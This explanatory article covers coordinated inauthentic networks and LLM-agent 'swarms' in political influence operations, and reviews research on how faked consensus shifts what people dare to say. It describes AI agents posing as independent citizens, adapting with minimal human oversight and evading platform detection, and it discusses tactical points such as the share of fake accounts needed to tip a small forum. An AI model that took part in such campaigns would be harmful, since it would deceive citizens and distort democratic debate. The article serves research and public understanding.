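# Coordinated AI agents and the shifting of political norms

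## What coordinated account networks and AI agent swarms are

A coordinated account network is a group of social media accounts that one operator directs, though each appears to belong to an independent person. Governments, parties and private firms use such networks in influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway public opinion or political behaviour while hiding who is behind them. The accounts praise a candidate, attack critics, or make a position look more popular than it is. Until recently, paid staff or simple scripts did the posting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the posts and decide what each account does next. Researchers have begun to use the term AI swarm for a network in which many such programs work together with little human direction.

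Besides spreading falsehoods, a network of a hundred accounts can mislead readers about how many of their fellow citizens share a view, even if every post is true or just an opinion. If people adjust what they say in public to what they think others accept, the network could change what people feel able to say about politics without changing anyone's own views.

### Bots, troll farms and astroturfing

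Four terms overlap in this field because each picks out a different feature of a network.

A social bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. The term covers bots with any purpose, and many post storm warnings or answer customers' questions. Bots are also used politically. In Turkey, for example, operators had thousands of bots post nonsense containing a chosen hashtag and then delete the posts. This pushed the hashtag onto Twitter's list of trending topics and left little trace of how it got there.

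Troll farms rely on people. Facebook's *October 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined a troll farm as a group of operators who work in the same place and use fake accounts to mislead the public about who they are. Facebook had just removed one run by Nicaragua's government and ruling party. Its operators were mostly staff of the state telecommunications and postal institute, working from the postal headquarters in Managua. Some of its 937 Facebook accounts and 363 Instagram accounts posed as students from a university at the centre of the 2018 protests. The operators posted during office hours, nine to five on weekdays, with a dip at lunchtime.

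Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a term from the platform rules of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Gleicher (2018), in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns*, explained it for Facebook as people or organisations creating networks of accounts "to mislead others about who they are, or what they're doing". Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy uses the term for especially sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or to seem authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier condition that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Facebook's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* (2019) reports that, after a tip from US law enforcement, the company took down 107 Pages, groups and accounts, plus 41 Instagram accounts, in a network that originated in Russia and operated in Ukraine.

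The rule applies regardless of what the posts contain. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, Facebook regards content as an unreliable sign of a deceptive campaign because such campaigns reuse real people's posts, and real people unwittingly share posts written by the campaigns.

Astroturfing means faking a grassroots movement, and is named after AstroTurf, the artificial grass. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, define it as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting on their own. They studied South Korea's 2012 presidential election, in which agents of the National Intelligence Service used Twitter to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Court proceedings later exposed 1,008 of the accounts. An astroturfing campaign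 is deceptive even if everything it posts is accurate, because it hides who is speaking and pretends that they are independent. Bots are one tool for astroturfing, as Keller and colleagues point out, but many bots are used for other purposes, and many astroturfing accounts are run by people.

A single network can therefore fit several of these labels. The Nicaraguan network was a troll farm because of how it was staffed, and it engaged in astroturfing because it faked grassroots support. It also broke Facebook's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

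### Why genuine movements look coordinated too

In any campaign, honest or not, a group of people sends similar messages. Supporters of a real cause share a hashtag, copy a slogan they like and react to the same news on the same evening. Parties openly encourage this. Shannon McGregor, a University of North Carolina researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, calls enlisting supporters in coordinated social media efforts "a routine campaign practice". Honest and dishonest campaigns also mix, because established organisations help grassroots movements organise and sincere believers join astroturfing campaigns.

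*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) accordingly treats coordination as a matter of degree, with unrelated users at one end and centrally directed campaigns at the other. Grassroots movements fall in the middle. Their participants take cues from one another instead of from a central organizer, so their messages should spread in a cascade, over a longer time and with more variation than those of a centrally directed campaign. The researchers checked this against #allesindenArm, a German campaign for COVID-19 vaccination that they judged to be genuine. Although some participants coordinated openly, the campaign's accounts posted or reposted identical messages at about the same time about as rarely as randomly chosen users did.

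That is one campaign on one platform, and the contrast depends on operators leaving obvious traces. When a platform mistakes a genuine movement for an operation, it harms citizens who are doing something ordinary.

### Norms, attitudes and votes

A political norm is a group's shared expectation about what its members may acceptably say or do in politics. Norms can concern conduct, such as conceding a lost election, or which opinions a person can voice without losing friends. Disapproval is usually the only penalty for breaking a norm.

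Suppose a town is about to hold a referendum on a new housing estate, and one resident supports it. Every parent she has heard discuss it at the school gate is against it, so she changes the subject when it comes up. A month later, she votes for the estate in a secret ballot. Her vote matches her private attitude, which is what she thinks whether or not she says it. Her silence comes from a perceived norm, which is her belief about what most people around her do or approve of. That belief could easily be wrong, since some of the other parents may be keeping quiet for the same reason.

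If fifty fake accounts in the town's Facebook group then denounce the estate, she may become even more careful about what she says without changing her attitude or her vote. Neither an opinion poll that asked only what she thinks nor the referendum result would show this change. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and assume that residents have changed their minds because the Facebook group has turned hostile to the estate.

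### What makes a network a swarm

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as posting or replying, and keeps a memory of them. A common starting point for what happens when an operator runs many of them together is the definition that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues gave in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), a policy article in the journal *Science* that January. Under it, a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

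1. The agents keep persistent identities and memory. An account that belonged to a retired teacher in March still belongs to one in June, with the same opinions and the same old quarrels.
2. They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
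5. They can deploy across several platforms.

Older coordinated networks relied on repetition. Their operators scheduled posts by hand or ran rigid scripts, trying to inflate engagement counts until a platform's ranking algorithm promoted their posts. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do far more, including mapping communities and testing messages at machine speed, though much of this is extrapolated from component technologies.

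Nine months later, a different team with the same lead author made the concept more precise so that researchers could test for it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks in Africa, uses five dimensions: multiplicity, coordination, persistence, adaptation and collective agency. Collective agency means that the system itself can divide up tasks, share information and shift effort between tasks. Each dimension is a matter of degree. The new definition drops working across platforms and requires only some degree of operational autonomy instead of "minimal" oversight, so a network could meet this October definition but not the January one.

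The October paper also arranges AI-enabled operations on a ladder of four levels. An invented campaign against a fuel tax shows the differences:

- At the level of AI-assisted content production, a staff member asks a chatbot for forty versions of a complaint about the tax and posts them.
- With coordinated synthetic personas, forty accounts each have a name, a job and a style of their own, but a human manager still decides what the campaign says and when.
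- In an adaptive multi-agent campaign, complaints about rural buses draw more replies than complaints about prices, and the agents switch to buses without waiting for an instruction.
- In a goal-revising swarm, the agents also change their intermediate aims. They might set out to discredit the local newspaper first, and reassign ten accounts to the task.

Schroeder and colleagues use "swarm" only for the top level, which they regard as speculative, but their definition also fits the adaptive campaign below it. Whether an operation counts as a swarm does not depend on its volume. A million AI-written posts do not make a swarm, and neither do a thousand accounts that repost a central message on a fixed schedule. An employee who manages a dozen fake profiles with a chatbot's help is running a more familiar kind of AI-assisted influence operation.

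*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes an arrangement that fits none of these categories neatly, which it calls cyborg propaganda. The campaign's accounts belong to real, verified people. An organiser sends them a directive through an app, and a language model rewrites it for each person using their posting history, syntax and rhythm. The posts appear spontaneous but are coordinated. Because the accounts are authentic, rules that depend on fake identities barely apply.

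As of October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale, but smaller campaigns had already taken place. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), cites US officials and security researchers who described hundreds of agents opening fake accounts and coordinating their messages with minimal human involvement. These campaigns were crude. They had considerable autonomy, but a swarm also needs lasting personas and the ability to adapt.

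### The chain an operation has to complete

To change a norm, an operation must obtain accounts, coordinate them, reach people, change what those people believe others think, and change what they then say or do. If any step fails, the effect stops there.

Platforms' automatic defences first take effect when operators obtain accounts. The Nicaraguan operators created more fake accounts between April and June 2018 than in any other period, and Facebook's systems detected and disabled some of these accounts.

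Keller and colleagues draw on economics to explain why coordination is difficult. The organiser wants varied, convincing personas, but hired workers mainly want to be paid, and copying and pasting is quicker. Because an organiser can easily count accounts and posts but needs time to judge their quality, workers tend to do the minimum that will be accepted. Disguising the coordination also has drawbacks. Staggering the posts means fewer of them in a given week, fresh wording takes effort, and small talk added for realism can obscure the message. Language models could reduce many of these problems, since software needs no wages and does not cut corners to save effort.

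The posts then have to reach real users, preferably more than a few. When the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, worked on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, according to a figure Schroeder and colleagues cite in the *Science* article. In the October paper, they argue that journalists and other well-connected people could also carry a manufactured online mood to radio listeners who never saw a post. Radio is still the most widely used source of news across the 38 African countries in a recent survey.

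Posts can change a reader's view of what others think only if she treats them as evidence about people who matter to her. The resident in the housing example has no reason to change her view of the town if she recognises the accounts as fake, thinks they belong to outsiders, or has just talked to six neighbours who like the plan. Even if she concludes that the town is hostile to it, she may still speak up.

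Some made-up numbers show how quickly the losses mount. Let an operation aim at a million people, of whom one in ten sees its posts. One in ten of those revises their idea of what others think, and one in ten of those changes what they say:

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,000

If any factor in that product is zero, the result is zero. Doubling the audience doubles the result only if the later fractions stay the same, and they may well shrink if a flood of posts makes readers suspicious. Large totals from early in the chain are therefore weak evidence of the final effect. About 585,000 accounts followed at least one of the Nicaraguan network's Pages, which is a rough measure of potential reach but not of what followers came to believe about other Nicaraguans. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly finds that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign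 influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

An operation that fails to shift a norm can still do other kinds of damage. The Nicaraguan operators mass-reported critics' accounts to get them taken down, mostly without success. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news of the manipulation is enough to spread distrust.

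The multiplication also leaves out the influence that the thousand people who change what they say have on others, which could work in an operator's favour. These people are real, and their friends and colleagues take the change as honest evidence of what others think. It can keep spreading after the platform has deleted every fake account.

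## How apparent agreement changes political norms

Most people don't know how their fellow citizens feel about a political issue, so they go by what they hear and read. Someone deciding whether to voice a view first notices how many others seem to hold it. From that she forms a perceived norm and guesses how people would react if she spoke up. She then weighs that reaction against how much she wants to speak, and her choice affects what the next person sees. Like the resident who kept quiet about the housing estate, she can fall silent without changing her private attitude.

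Her impression can be badly wrong even when nobody is faking anything. In what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a view, wrongly believe that most others accept it, and act accordingly. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) gives the example of 1968, when most White Americans substantially overestimated how many other Whites supported racial segregation. Such errors can last because each person's caution looks like agreement to everyone else. EHN's *Most Americans worry about climate change* describes a current case, in which most Americans see climate change as a major threat but hesitate to talk about it because they think they are in the minority.

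A norm that rests on such an error is fragile. Bursztyn and colleagues cite the economist Timur Kuran's account of the late Soviet Union, where many people opposed the regime but thought that others supported it. A referendum would quickly have corrected that belief. Fake accounts could help sustain a mistaken belief like this. They could also imitate its correction by making a rare view look as if it had been common all along.

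### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist, described in 1974 how such errors can grow. People fear isolation, so those who sense that they are outnumbered speak less. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which discourages more of them, until everyone seems to hold the same position. She called this the spiral of silence. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) points out that a minority can prevail by being more confident and therefore louder. The theory is about what people express, and does not predict that they will change their minds.

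Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked active members of 12 political communities on Reddit whether they would post on contentious topics. In the 439 responses, 72.1% of those who felt they were in the minority stayed silent. That figure alone does not show that feeling outnumbered caused the silence, because most members of online forums say little anyway. The German science news service idw reported on a four-week field experiment with 520 people in six Reddit communities, in which a minority of very active users drove the discussion. People who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful were more likely to keep quiet.

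Other research does link silence to the climate of opinion. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies and found that people who perceive a hostile climate tend to express themselves less. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, used three waves of a survey about unemployment and found that silence and the climate of opinion change together over time, as the theory requires.

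The experimental evidence is less consistent. When researchers offered to post Americans' views on polarising issues on a public Twitter page under their real names, they saw only weak signs of conformity and silencing, most of them not statistically significant. However, telling participants that many others were willing to speak up reduced self-censorship. People with strong opinions also tend to speak whatever the prevailing opinion, so the theory applies best to those who are unsure or only mildly committed.

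### Thresholds and the strength of the response

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple way to work out what a crowd will do from the dispositions of its members. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are shouting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would shout and nobody would join. The two crowds are almost identical, but a passer-by would call one furious and the other calm. Adding a single fake shouter to the calm crowd would be enough to get everyone shouting.

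That crowd is balanced on a knife edge, and most groups probably aren't. What a fake network can achieve depends on how strongly people respond to what they see, which a small calculation with invented numbers makes clear. Let *r* be the share of real people who voice a view and *b* the fake share of visible accounts, all of which voice it. If readers cannot tell the fakes apart, the share of accounts they see voicing the view is

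x = b + (1 − b)r

Suppose 20% of residents in each of two towns voice the view when there are no fakes. In the conformist town, the share of residents who voice it is r = 0.04 + 0.8x, where x is the visible share of support, so each extra 10 points of visible support lead another 8% of residents to voice it. In the independent-minded town, r = 0.16 + 0.2x, and the same 10 points lead only another 2% to do so.

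An operator now supplies 10% of the visible accounts. Visible support rises at once from 20% to 28% in both towns. In the conformist town, the share of residents who speak goes up to 26%, which lifts visible support to 34%, which brings the share who speak to 31%. The process settles where *r* reproduces itself:

r = 0.04 + 0.8(0.1 + 0.9r) = 0.12 + 0.72r, so r = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

For the independent-minded town, the same steps give

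r = 0.16 + 0.2(0.1 + 0.9r) = 0.18 + 0.18r, so r = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

The same operation gains 23 points in one town and 2 in the other. The number of fake accounts alone is not enough to predict which town will see the larger gain.

With responses like these, both towns drift back to 20% after the platform deletes the fakes. But the change can be permanent if some residents speak only once enough others do. Suppose that 20% of residents always voice the view and another 40% join them once at least 25% of visible accounts do. Without fakes, support stays at 20%. If fakes make up 10% of accounts, visible support reaches 28%, so the other group joins and 60% of residents now voice the view. After the fakes are deleted, visible support is still 60%, well above the 25% threshold.

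Small forums are much easier targets than large platforms. Reaching ten percent would take about 22 fake accounts in a town's Facebook group with 200 active members, but more than five million on a platform with 50 million active users.

The response in these equations combines two effects that experiments can measure separately: how much visible posts change what people believe about others, and how much those beliefs change what people say in public.

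### What people say when a view seems popular

Bursztyn and colleagues measured how beliefs affect public behaviour. Between August and October 2018, they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area for an online survey. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that Trump had won locally and others that Clinton had.

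They then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, whose founder they quoted as wanting a clear "European-American majority". Half the participants learned that a website for people from their area would show the results only as percentages. The wording for the other half suggested that their names might appear beside their decisions. These shares authorised the donation:

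| | Private decision | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heard that Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Heard that Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

News of a local Trump victory barely changed what people did in private, but in public it removed the reluctance seen in the Clinton group. It also changed the perceived norm. Participants who heard that Trump had won thought that 50.1% of Pittsburgh voters agreed with the founder's statement, compared with 42.6% in the Clinton group.

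From these figures, Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of perceived popularity raised public donations by 2.3 points. They call the estimate suggestive, partly because they asked about perceptions only after the donation, and people who had just donated might have exaggerated how many others agreed with them. The response is far steeper than in the conformist town, but 2.3 cannot simply replace 0.8 in the equation, because it measures how people respond to a change in their beliefs about how many others agree. A few posts may change those beliefs much less than an election result does.

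A norm also depends on how harshly people punish those who break it. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,830 people who had identified as Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave an average of $0.88 to those who had donated publicly in an area they believed Trump had won, and $0.78 to $0.81 to other donors. Only 8% gave nothing to the public donors in the Trump area, compared with 18% to 22% for the other donors. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a public donor in a Trump area might just have been trying to please the neighbours, so the donation was weaker evidence about the person.

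The Pittsburgh comparison cannot show whether news of Trump's win removed a stigma or news of Clinton's win created one. An earlier experiment by the same team, run around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's win removed a stigma, because the gap between private and public donations disappeared in the week after it. The team also found a similar pattern when it directly varied how popular anti-Muslim views seemed to be. Neither is an independent replication.

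The larger gap between these experiments and influence operations is in the kind of evidence participants received. An election counts millions of secret choices, so a sensible reader would give it more weight than a row of comments. The experiments also covered a short period. Bursztyn and colleagues think private views could eventually change too, as people hear more of what others now feel free to say.

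### Forged comments and false votes

Online comments can change how people perceive public opinion. Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence*, found that a fairly small number of online opinions considerably changed how much public support people thought there was for evicting violent immigrants. Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, tested the sort of comment that an influence operation would post. They put pro-Russian comments under invented news items about the poisoning of former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, gas attacks in Syria, and interference in the 2016 US election. Each item had only two comments, according to EU vs Disinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation. These were enough to shift readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction.

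For *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed such comments to 2,353 people and found that the comments could also change readers' own opinions and make them less certain. Mašina's *Manufacturing consent or apathy* describes German research on pro-Russian comments and attributes the change in opinion to a change in the perceived norm. Readers came to think that the public held Russia less responsible, and then held it less responsible themselves.

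In Pittsburgh, by contrast, private behaviour did not change. The kind of question may explain the difference. Hardly anyone has first-hand knowledge of who poisoned Skripal, so it makes some sense to treat other people's opinions as evidence. Views on immigration depend more on values and years of argument, so learning how their neighbours voted gives people little reason to revise them. If that is right, synthetic consensus should change private attitudes mostly on questions of fact that people cannot check for themselves.

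Zerback and colleagues also tried to protect readers by warning them beforehand. The warnings worked only if they rebutted the specific arguments the comments later made, and their effect soon wore off.

In these experiments, researchers showed the comments directly to participants. In a real feed, the same two comments compete for attention with hundreds of other posts and with what a reader's friends say. Earlier research cited by Cabrera and colleagues found that what people see online only slightly affects their estimate of overall opinion.

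Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias*, avoided the problem by experimenting on a working news site where users chose what to look at. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* compares the site to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments. One false upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. False downvotes had no comparable effect because other users corrected them. The false upvote worked partly by changing people's judgment and partly by getting more of them to vote. Its effect varied by topic.

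Upvotes are anonymous and carry no risk, so this experiment provides little evidence about what people dare to say under their own names. It is more relevant to which opinions they see, because many sites show highly rated comments first. A few early votes from an operator could decide which opinions later readers think are popular. On this site, at least, the operator would have done better to upvote allies than to downvote opponents.

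### Committed minorities in human groups

Fake accounts can also push for a norm by acting as a committed minority, the part of a group that holds to one position whatever the others do. Earlier studies had estimated that such a minority must make up 10% to 40% of a group to change its norm. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 194 people randomly divided into ten online groups.

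In each round, players met a random partner, looked at the same picture of a face, and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. They saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name.

In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, the new name failed, and an average of only 6% of the other players were using it at the end. In all five groups with 25% to 31%, a majority adopted it. One group where the name failed had just one fewer confederate than a group where it succeeded.

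Ten groups are too few to determine the tipping point precisely, so Centola and colleagues rely on a model in which players choose the name that would have earned them the most in their last dozen or so encounters. In the model, the tipping point is 24.3% for large populations, and lower if people have short memories. The researchers do not expect 25% to hold for social conventions in general.

Naming a face also differs from politics because nobody minds what the face is called, and every player gains by matching. A political norm usually serves some people's interests at the expense of others', and following it shows which side someone is on. Unlike a player who types a matching name, a trade unionist does not profit from echoing an employer's view of strikes, and may win respect by refusing. Centola and colleagues recognise that emotional commitment adds resistance. When they gave the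 agents in their model a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger. But the bias only made those agents slower to switch, and they still had no reason to want the old name to win.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a large laboratory experiment in which participants had a stake in the outcome. Their preferences shifted gradually, so they had to weigh what they would gain by abandoning the norm against what they would lose by not conforming. Predicting norm change is much harder outside the laboratory. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler explain in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that it is difficult to know at a given moment whether a norm still reflects people's attitudes.

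Some political norms are closer to the naming game, such as which term for a policy counts as neutral or how rude forum members may be to one another. Centola and colleagues suggest studying standards of civility on Facebook. On such matters people mainly want to fit in, and a persistent minority has a better chance of changing the norm than it would on abortion or taxes. Groups of LLM agents can also tip in similar games, but they have even less at stake than paid volunteers.

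A share of accounts online also differs from a share of players because some accounts post far more than others, whereas each confederate met one partner per round, like every other player. If 1% of a forum's accounts post 25 times as often as the other members, they write about a fifth of its posts. Readers may notice and discount those posts if they all come from a few names, which gives an operator a reason to spread them over many believable personas.

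### Simulations in which a few bots tip the balance

A 2019 simulation by Ross and others put the necessary share far lower, at 2% to 4% of accounts. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues later reused its rules and set them out in full:

- Each agent permanently holds one of two opinions, with even odds of either.
- It has a fixed willingness to censor itself and a changing level of confidence, and it speaks when its confidence is the higher of the two.
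- At each step, it looks at its neighbours in the network. If *s* of those speaking support it and *o* oppose it, its confidence shifts by (s − o)/(s + o), which the model then rescales. Three supporters and one opponent give a push of +0.5.
- Silent neighbours count for nothing, so one agent's silence can set off others.

Bots are agents that never stop speaking. In a highly polarised setting, a bot share of 2% to 4% could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position in the network and its density. With opinions evenly split and no bots, each side should win about half the time. If the two-in-three figure counts the runs that the bots' side won, the bots raised its chances from about 50% to about 67%, which is a real advantage but much less than control over the outcome.

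Cabrera and colleagues assumed an evenly split public, and when they varied their assumptions one at a time, this one made the most difference. Minority views could survive if at least about 30 percent of people held them, but below that almost nobody voiced them. The result therefore concerns closely divided publics, and it gives little reason to think that a few bots could help a view survive if only one person in ten holds it.

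The agents also know nothing about public opinion except what their neighbours say. Real people have families and colleagues, read polls and watch television. *Bringing Reference Groups Back* (Wang, 2014) simulated agents that also took account of the groups they belonged to. A spiral of silence was then no longer guaranteed, and lasted only if the mass media were strong enough relative to those groups. *Social bots and mass media manipulated public opinion through dual opinion climate* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) found that bots and mass media weaken each other when they push in opposite directions.

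People in social networks also cluster into communities. Cabrera and colleagues divided 1,000 agents into communities and found that those who held an opinion were less likely to fall silent everywhere when the communities were smaller, more numerous and less connected. An operator who wanted to change a national norm would have to change it in many communities at once, although each one could take little effort.

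Models with other rules produce different outcomes. In *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), ordinary agents can change their stance but bots cannot. When bots made up 10% of accounts and held the same mix of views as the ordinary agents, they slowed the drift towards the majority opinion without stopping it. When half the bots were negative and half neutral, they mostly stopped the majority opinion from spreading and left the network divided. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) presents one model in which a loud minority dominates the discussion and another in which agents come to agree in private but still disagree in public.

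The models even conflict on which kind of bot is most effective. In the 2019 simulation, the best-connected agent's opinion became the consensus 60% to 70% of the time, which suggests placing bots at the centre of the network. Keijzer and Mäs (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The strength of weak bots*. In their model, people are more likely to adopt a belief from someone who already resembles them. A very active bot pulls its contacts so far towards its own views that they no longer resemble their friends, and the friends stop listening. A less active bot with few contacts changes them slowly enough that they can still pass its beliefs on.

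Which model fits better depends partly on how real bots connect to people. Under the rules Cabrera and colleagues describe, agents listen to every neighbour who speaks and give each equal weight. Keijzer and Mäs cite studies of actual platforms that found bots were well connected to one another but connected to only a few human users.

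## What bot networks and troll farms have measurably achieved

For networks run by people or simple scripts, researchers have measured how many real users the posts reached and some of what happened afterward. Most of the evidence comes from Twitter in 2016 and 2017.

Every estimate of influence compares what happened with what would have happened without the network. Researchers can't observe the second case, so they approximate it, for example with people who received few of the posts or a statistical model that leaves out the bots. A poor approximation makes the estimate unreliable. What the estimate means also depends on which step the study measures, from how many people the posts reached to how people voted.

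### Reach

Researchers have studied the Internet Research Agency's campaign before the US presidential election of November 2016 more closely than most such campaigns. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) draws on a panel of 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them from April until just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to the Agency.

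About 63% of the panel had at least one Agency post in their timelines, which would equal 32 million of the estimated 51 million American adults on Twitter. But 1% of the panel, only about 15 people, received 70% of the Agency's posts, and 10% received 98%. Exposure to other sources was also concentrated, but less so, with the most exposed 1% receiving 24% of posts from news media and 37% of posts from politicians. In the last month of the campaign, the average panel member received about 4 Agency posts a day and the median member received none, compared with averages of 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

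The posts also went mainly to people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. Few people followed the Agency's accounts directly, and by election day 75% to 80% of exposures came from retweets by ordinary accounts. This may have made the posts more persuasive, because readers could take a retweet as a sign that someone they had chosen to follow agreed.

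These figures count posts that could have appeared in a person's timeline, whether or not the person read them. They also depend on Twitter's list of Agency accounts, which outsiders cannot check. The companies' own totals are even harder to interpret. Facebook said that 126 million users could have seen the Russian content over two years, while Twitter reported 288 million views in two and a half months. These totals cannot be compared because one counts people and the other counts views.

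### Engagement

Bots look more powerful in studies of what people share. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) tracked 13.6 million tweets posted between May 2016 and March 2017 that linked to articles from 120 websites. Fact-checkers and news organisations had identified these sites as regular publishers of unreliable material. Botometer, a machine-learning tool that scores how automated an account looks, labelled 6% of a random sample of the sharing accounts as bots, and these sent 31% of the tweets. The average bot therefore sent about seven times as many of these tweets as the average other account.

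People retweeted articles posted by likely bots almost as much as those posted by other people. Bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared, and they often mentioned users with many followers. Shao and colleagues suggest that this early push helps articles go viral. But the timing would look much the same if bots automatically posted everything certain websites published and readers then picked out the articles they liked. Articles with more bot tweets also drew more human tweets, but bots may also tweet more about stories that appeal to people.

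In *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021) studied the timing of tweets around two votes in 2016, the UK's referendum on leaving the EU in June and the US election in November. They collected tweets from the month before and the month after each vote, sorted them by the side they supported, and grouped them into ten-minute intervals. They counted an account as a bot if it behaved suspiciously on most days, for example by posting at least ten tweets or repeating the same text three times.

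Each extra tweet from a pro-Leave bot was associated with about two extra pro-Leave tweets from people within the same ten minutes. For Remain, the figure was about 0.7. People hardly responded to bots from the opposing side, and the extra activity faded within two to four hours.

Reading this as the bots' influence assumes that people can react to bots within ten minutes but bots do not react to people that quickly. The data give some support for that assumption. In the first ten minutes after people posted ten fairly popular tweets about Brexit, other people retweeted them about 40 times and bots about twice. A common cause is a bigger worry, since a politician's gaffe on television could prompt both bots and people to tweet. Controlling for the number of stories on news sites barely changed the results, but that control misses events that spread on Twitter before a news site covers them.

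The definition of a bot is also unreliable, because it would include a retired campaigner who tweets about Brexit fifteen times a day. Gorodnichenko and colleagues report that their labels matched Botometer's for 90% of accounts. However, they labelled only 0.24% of the accounts in the Brexit sample as bots, so labelling every account human would have matched Botometer about as often. Better evidence for the labels is that half of the accounts they labelled as bots had since disappeared from Twitter, compared with around 20% of those they labelled human.

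Results like these do not hold everywhere. *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* cites some earlier studies that found many bots but only a limited effect on the conversation.

### The cascade without the coordinated accounts

A cascade is the tree of retweets that grows from one post. The natural way to measure a fake account's contribution is to compare the cascade with the one that would have grown without the account, but this comparison is hard to make.

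Suppose Ana posts a claim, and Ben, Carla and Dan retweet it. Four more people retweet it from Ben and one from Carla, making eight retweets. If Ben's account is fake, deleting it and the retweets that came through it removes five of the eight. But if two of those four people also follow Dan and would have retweeted the claim from him, it would have had five retweets without Ben, so he added only three, counting his own. Deletion can also underestimate his contribution, because his retweet may have led Twitter's ranking algorithm to show the claim to people who follow none of these accounts.

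Shao and colleagues disconnected accounts one by one from a network of 227,363 accounts and counted the articles and retweets that remained. Disconnecting the accounts with the highest bot scores eliminated more articles than disconnecting the most active accounts. Disconnecting the most influential accounts, most of which were probably human, eliminated even more. The method assumes that nobody else would have shared the same articles, so it probably overstates what removing bots would achieve.

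Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, sidestep the missing cascade by asking how well placed the coordinated accounts were. They count the ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from a coordinated one, then divide by the highest count that the same number of accounts could have reached anywhere in that cascade:

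ρ = observed influence / best possible influence

If Carla's account is the only fake one, her count is 1. Ben's position would have given her 4, so ρ = 0.25. Checking every placement would take too long in a cascade of thousands, so the algorithm starts at the tips of the tree and works back towards the author. At each account, it stores the best result for the branch below if the account is coordinated and the best result if it is not.

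The researchers applied this to 4,116 cascades from the 2019 UK general election. Twitter's data link every retweet to the original post, so they had to guess the paths by assuming people retweet from the most recent retweeter they follow. In larger cascades with more coordinated accounts, ρ settled at around 0.1.

A ρ of 0.1 does not mean that the coordinated accounts caused a tenth of the spread. A network could score 0.1 and still add thousands of retweets, or score 1 in a cascade that would have grown just as large without it. The accounts were also known only to have behaved alike, and some may have belonged to genuine party supporters.

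### State networks aimed at domestic audiences

Governments also run networks to influence their own citizens. Researchers know a lot about what these networks post but very little about the effects.

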